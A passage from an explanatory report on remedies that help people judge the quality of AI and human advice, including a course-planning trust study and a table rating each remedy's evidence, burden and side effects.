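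Professional licensing is another route, in which a qualified person uses the AI and answers for the result. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) simulated this arrangement with 157 people planning their university courses. A human advisor sometimes overlooked an invalid course choice, and in some versions an AI caught the mistake. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable. People trusted the human advisor less after a mistake, but didn't trust the AI more for catching it.

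The clients in that experiment got good advice without having to judge it, which is the purpose of such safeguards. But if clients punish advisors for errors that a check has caught, as these clients' reactions suggest they might, advisors have a reason to hide their checks.

### Comparing the remedies

The ratings of evidence in this table are judgments, and they concern whether the remedy leads to better decisions.

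| Remedy | What it does | Evidence | Burden on the user | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sources | Probably raises D | Moderate, but people chose whether to check | About twice the time | Bad sources can mislead |
| Asking a second source | Should raise D if the errors differ | Calculation only | Another consultation | False reassurance when errors are shared |
| Answering first or waiting | Probably raises D | Moderate for simulated AI, mixed for language models | Effort on every question | People accept slightly less good advice |
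| Adding explanations | Raises acceptance of right and wrong answers | Good | Little | More confidence in wrong answers |
| Showing sources | Raises D | Good, from one experiment with accurate sources | Little | Unread links add credibility |
| Stating doubt | Raises D if doubt matches errors | Moderate | Little | People reject some right answers |
| Withholding doubtful advice | Leaves fewer errors to catch | Weak | Users must decide alone | May put off people who need help |
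| Disclosing accuracy | Helps tell advisors apart | Moderate, from one experiment | Little | An average may not fit the question |
| Independent tests with real users | Identify poor advisors for everyone | Good at finding faults, untested as a guide for users | None, if someone acts on the results | Results go out of date |
| Suitability duties and licensing | Make a firm or professional responsible | Weak for AI advice | None | May raise costs and limit access |

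Feedback after each decision, as in Jones and colleagues' study, would be among the most useful ways to help people tell advisors apart, but it requires knowing the right answer, which nobody can supply for most of the questions people need advice on.

Accurate sources have the best case among the measures a designer could adopt now, since they raised D and people liked them. Users are less likely to welcome forcing and highlighting. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people found the advice less helpful with any of the three additions, and in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the people who liked the system best did worst when the AI was wrong. A developer who trains or selects a chatbot by its users' approval will tend to remove such features, so they may last only where a regulator or professional body requires them.
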